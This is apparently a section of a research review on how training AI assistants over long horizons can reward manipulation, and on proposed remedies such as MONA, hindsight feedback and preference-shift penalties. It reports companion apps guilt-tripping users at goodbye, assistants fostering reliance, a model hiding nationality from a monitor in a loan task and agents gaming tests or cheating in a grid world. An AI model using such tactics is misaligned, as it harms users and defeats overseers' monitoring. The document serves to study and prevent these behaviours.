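Companion apps are a closer example of the influence incentive, because their makers earn more when users stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six of them. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then a program sent a goodbye and recorded the app's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4 per cent of 1,000 replies used guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there. None of the 200 replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did so.

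The researchers then measured the effect of such replies on 1,161 American adults. Each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies at random:

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
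| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while anger led people to send more messages without staying longer. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The participants were paid to chat and told when to say goodbye, so people who choose when to leave may respond differently.

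This experiment is causal evidence of a capability, since it shows that a single message can change what people do. The experiment by Shen and co-authors on assistants with hidden incentives is the same kind of evidence. Neither shows that training on feedback would produce such messages.

Training might explain the companion apps' replies, but a developer could also write the tactic into a character's instructions, or a model could imitate dialogue from fiction. The differences between apps don't obviously favour training as the explanation. In 2023, Chai's developer described training its chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used these tactics, at 13.5 per cent. PolyBuzz had the highest, at 59 per cent.

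In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and to criticise it to others. An objective based on how long users stay after saying goodbye would reward these messages, but one based on how many months they keep using the app might not.

### Approval of disempowering answers

Simulated users approve of harmful answers because researchers instruct them to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined whether real users also approve of such answers. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, using a program that summarises patterns without showing researchers the transcripts. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values.

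Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some conversations, Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, which users appeared to send almost unchanged. Some users later regretted sending messages that didn't sound like them.

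Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the premise that real feedback can favour answers that are bad for the user. But it is only a correlation, and people who ask about relationships, for example, may both rate more generously and be more likely to hand over a decision. Conversations with these risks also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues note that the mix of people giving feedback may have changed.

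They also tested a reward model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers higher. On artificial prompts, it sometimes gave the more disempowering response the higher score. This shows a flaw in the reward, but it doesn't show what an assistant trained on that reward would learn.

### Comparing horizons

No published experiment appears to change only the training horizon and measure manipulation. The nearest comparisons measure the quality of the assistant's answers. Suh and colleagues trained assistants with single-turn and multi-turn reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm, judges and scoring rules. Of the multi-turn assistants, only the one trained with the most human-like user simulator consistently matched or beat the single-turn assistant. The single-turn assistant learned from real conversation histories, while the multi-turn ones learned mostly from simulated ones,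 so the horizon wasn't the only difference.

Gao and colleagues came closer when they scored the model's own conversations either at the current turn or at the end, but they too measured only which answers a judge preferred. The same design would work for studying manipulation. In action advice, for example, one copy of a model could learn from each message's rating alone, and another from that rating plus the later ones. Both would have the same users and number of turns. If both copies learned to encourage harmful actions, immediate approval would be enough to explain it. If only the second did, the cause would be the reward for changing what the user does next.

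## Ways to train over long horizons without rewarding manipulation

In the earlier examples, a message that makes a user reliant on the assistant and a hard maths exercise both earned 0.5 now and an average of 0.75 later, while the alternative earned 0.6 both times. Ratings alone therefore can't distinguish the message from the exercise. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety data and filtering out harmful conversations, which changes the training examples but not the objective. Other proposals change the horizon, the reward or how changes in the user count towards the return. Each needs information that the ratings don't contain.

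### A short horizon with a far-sighted judge

A myopic objective gives no credit for making the user reliant, but it gives none for teaching her either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make up for the lost foresight with a judge's forecast. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and each message earns

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,y) = r(s,y) + r^A(s,y)$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the message improves later prospects. The overseer can be a person, a reward model or even a research team, but must judge the message without seeing what follows. Training then maximises this sum one turn at a time, as if $\gamma$ were 0. The researchers prove that the resulting agent has no instrumental control incentive on any later state or reward. It can still gain by making a bad message look wise to the overseer.

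In the reliance example, the later rating of 0.75 no longer counts. Encouraging reliance lowers the immediate rating by 0.1, so training favours it only if the judge's approval of it exceeds that of candid advice by more than 0.1. The hard exercise also needs an approval advantage of more than 0.1, which it should get if the judge is good at assessing teaching.

The judge needs a more exact forecast to score clarifying questions. In the Portland example, asking earns no immediate reward, so the assistant will learn to ask only if the judge values the question at more than the 0.7 earned by booking at once. A judge who expected 30 per cent of users to leave, when only 10 per cent do, would value the question at 0.63, and the assistant would learn not to ask.

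Two of the three experiments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one, the model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but very easy tests. When trained with MONA and the same rewards, the model scored lower on its own tests, but its code did better on separate tests.

In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, unlike MONA, taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, where a monitor missed it.

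The third test was a grid world in which an agent could block a camera and collect a reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses released data from a neural-network version to confirm that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5 per cent of the time and training with MONA never did.

These results are more informative about the short horizon than about the judge. In the loan task, the researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, rewarding mentions of nationality, and the results barely changed. In the main grid-world test, they computed the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Heath replaced this approval with learned classifiers, the best agent never cheated but did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time. It may have been too incompetent to cheat, since it trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in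 the original.

None of these tests includes a user. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) comes closer because it trains dialogue agents one turn at a time, rewarding them for advancing their final goal. But it trains them this way to save computation, and a misleading message can also earn the reward by advancing the goal.

The main drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good strategies that the judge doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, whose risks they consider limited. They also say MONA can't solve sycophancy, which earns reward within a single message.

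The judge also must not base its forecast on observed outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let a frozen model finish the task and used its result as the approval. The trained model went back to passing on the nationality. The Q-value network in *Iterative Policy Optimization* would create the same problem in conversation. If it learned from the ratings of reliant users, it would predict a later rating of 0.75 for the message that encourages reliance, and single-turn training would favour that message.

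### Feedback after the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, take nearly the opposite approach by letting the evaluator see the consequences before giving feedback. Suppose an assistant tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution when it doesn't. If she rates the conversation immediately, her rating depends on a false expectation the assistant created.

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated shopper talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A second language model then simulates what the shopper discovers about the purchase. An evaluator compares the conversation with another one only after this simulation, and standard methods such as PPO or DPO train the assistant on these comparisons. Exaggerating a television's resolution, for example, no longer helps the assistant, because the evaluation takes into account what the shopper later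 finds out.

Utility was 0 for buying nothing, $-1$ for buying something that lacked a required feature, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on its price. After PPO training on immediate feedback, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, on a scale from $-1$ to 1, but a utility of $-0.71$. With hindsight feedback, the rating was 0.41 and the utility 0.18. Utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own small model, rather than one ten times larger, simulated the outcomes.

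They also tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model with 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | $-0.16$ | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is good evidence that people's immediate ratings can hide a large difference in how well an assistant serves them. However, the conversations were very limited. Participants chose from a few fixed questions, read replies generated in advance and shopped for features the researchers had assigned.

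The reliance example shows where hindsight can fail. If the user gives only one rating, after the consequences, flattery earns 0.4, candid advice 0.6 and encouraging reliance 0.75. Hindsight removes the incentive to flatter but strengthens the incentive to encourage reliance, because the message encouraging reliance has changed the user who gives the rating. The theory behind the method assumes her preferences stay fixed. An outside evaluator might notice that she now checks with the assistant before texting her friends and mark the conversation down, but this depends on the evaluator's view of what is good for her.

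Hindsight preserves useful teaching, since the hard exercise also earns 0.75. As long as simulated users leave as often as real ones, it also rewards a clarifying question, because the evaluator sees the correct booking.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that hindsight feedback makes multi-step cheating possible again. The two sets of experiments are compatible. In the shop, the outcome depends on a fact that the assistant can't change. In the loan task, which is more like reliance, it depends on a later decision-maker whom the first message can influence.

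The simulation may also have to run for a long time. For rewards between 0 and 1, Liang and colleagues show that stopping after $N$ steps changes the difference between two policies' values by at most $\gamma^{N+1}/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound first falls below 0.1 at $N = 43$, so if each step is a day, the simulator has to predict about six weeks of the user's life to guarantee an error below 0.1.

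### Rewarding the user's outcome

Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences. *Position* (2026), a paper on optimising language models for well-being, proposes rewarding later outcomes instead, such as less regret or steady progress towards the user's goals. Providers would offer this as an optional mode. In the example of the quarrel, the reward might depend on whether the friends made up, regardless of the user's rating.

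An assistant could still earn this reward by making the user reliant. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests calling reliance appropriate if the person relies on the model and gets the desired outcome. If a user let the assistant write all her messages and made up with her friend, her reliance would meet this definition, even if she became worse at handling quarrels herself.

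Developers could also measure how people use the assistant. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) classifies personal requests by whether the user hands over a judgement. Asking the assistant to make a decision or write a personal message counts as handing it over, while asking it to suggest strategies or edit a message doesn't. The paper applies this scheme to 95,000 prompts from 1,015 people in a study of sycophantic assistants, and reports that assistants biased towards one perspective led to more requests that handed over a judgement.

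A penalty for increasing such requests would discourage the reliance message without obviously discouraging hard exercises or clarifying questions. But it would also penalise the assistant when people knowingly prefer to delegate.

### Ignoring gains that pass through the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* keeps the long horizon and the reward but changes the transition used to calculate the return. Developers first decide which parts of the user's state are delicate. Training then maximises the return $G$ that message $y$ would earn if it left the user in $z_0$, her state after a neutral message:

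$$\mathbb{E}\big[G(y,z_0)\big]$$

This is the ordinary expected return minus the gain from influence through the delicate state.

The result depends heavily on what developers call delicate. The table gives two-turn totals for the quarrel example without discounting:

| Delicate state | Candid advice | Encouraging reliance | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | **1.25** | 1.10 |
| Reliance | **1.20** | 1.10 | 1.10 |
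| Reliance and friendships | 1.20 | 1.10 | **1.30** |

Treating the user's reliance on the assistant as delicate works as intended. But if developers also treat the user's friendships as delicate, to stop the assistant from steering them, flattery becomes the best choice. An objective that excludes gains made through part of the user's state also excludes harm done through it, so the worsening quarrel no longer counts against flattery.

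If the student's understanding is treated as delicate, the hard exercise loses its later benefit and the assistant sets the easy one. If only her reliance is treated as delicate, the hard exercise keeps its advantage, but developers have to distinguish her reliance from her understanding. Clarifying questions keep their value because it comes from the information they provide. However, if the user's decision to stay is treated as delicate, asking counts as worth 0.90 however many users leave. The assistant would therefore ask even when 40 per cent of users leave and the true value is only 0.54.

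The paper tests the idea in two simulations. In the first, an agent can take a long path for a reward of 1 or push a person off a shorter path and earn 10. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while the path-specific agent takes the long path. If the person falls off for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

The second experiment uses the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues and treats users' interests as the delicate state. The method slowed the change in those interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But even random recommendations changed the simulated users' interests, because the users came to like whatever they saw. Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects, and an assistant that is always available might make people reliant on it even if it has no incentive to do so.

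Developers can't use experiments to identify the quantity this objective needs over more than one step, because they can't send a user the reliance message and then observe how the conversation would continue if the message had left her unchanged. They would need a simulator or strong assumptions about cause and effect.

### Penalising changes in preference

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, penalise shifts in preferences whether or not the system had an incentive to cause them. Their objective scores the items a user chooses in three ways:

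$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat r_t(u_t) + \nu_1\, \hat r_t(u_0) + \nu_2\, \hat r_t(u_t^{\text{rnd}})\Big]$$

Here $u_t$ stands for the user's current preferences, $u_0$ for her initial ones and $u_t^{\text{rnd}}$ for those she would have developed with random recommendations. The weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the penalty. The system does well only if its recommendations suit all three sets of preferences. A neural network learns from past interactions how preferences change, so developers can estimate the shifts before deployment.

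In a simulation with known preferences and equal weights on the three scores, the results were:

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | $-0.08$ | $-1.09$ | 6.33 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement (the first column) by 30 per cent, although the paper calls the loss slight. The sum rose partly because it was the training objective. When the researchers replaced the true preference dynamics with the learned model, it ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the sum for the unpenalised system trained in simulation, giving 7.17 instead of 3.36. Such an overestimate makes a manipulative system look safer than it is.

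In the reliance example, an unchanged user would rate each later answer 0.6. With equal weights, candid advice scores 3.60 over two turns and encouraging reliance scores 3.45, so the penalty is large enough to favor candid advice. Over ten turns, however, encouraging reliance scores higher, at 19.05 compared with 18.00. The gain in current ratings recurs on every turn, but the other two scores fall only on the first, because the later answers are just as good by the user's old standards.

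The same numbers apply to the hard exercise if the student would not otherwise have learned the material, so this objective discourages teaching over two turns and allows it over ten. The objective has little effect on the question about Portland, because that question doesn't change where the user wants to go.

Neither this paper nor the one on path-specific objectives tests a language model in conversation. In the papers covered here, hindsight feedback is the only change to the training objective that was tested with people using the resulting assistant.

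### What the user would otherwise have wanted

Long-term benefit is often a change in the user, so training can't simply reward or forbid all such changes. MONA relies on a judge to tell good changes from bad ones, and hindsight feedback relies on an evaluator and a forecast of the consequences. The two methods that alter or penalise changes in the user need a baseline for how she would have developed otherwise.

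Random recommendations are a rough baseline for a news feed, but random replies would make a chat assistant useless. A baseline built from normal assistant use may already include the reliance that developers want to prevent. In 68,000 public prompts, Cheng and colleagues found that people increasingly left personal judgements to assistants between 2023 and 2026, so a baseline from 2026 would include more reliance than one from 2023.

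Asking users doesn't fully solve this either. Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who tended to underestimate how often they handed over judgements. After seeing a report on their use, many were surprised and dissatisfied and planned to hand over fewer. A baseline drawn from their earlier behaviour would differ from one drawn from their later intentions, which the report had influenced.

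According to *Position*, developers have to decide over what period to measure well-being, whose interests to represent and what role the assistant should play. An opt-in mode could let the user make some of these decisions. If she says at the start that she wants to handle quarrels on her own, encouraging her to rely on the assistant counts as a failure, even if she later rates it highly. If a student asks to learn algebra, the assistant has a reason to set a hard exercise. Stated goals distinguish these two cases, which ratings can't do. But people may reasonably revise their goals as they learn, and the assistant may have influenced the revision.
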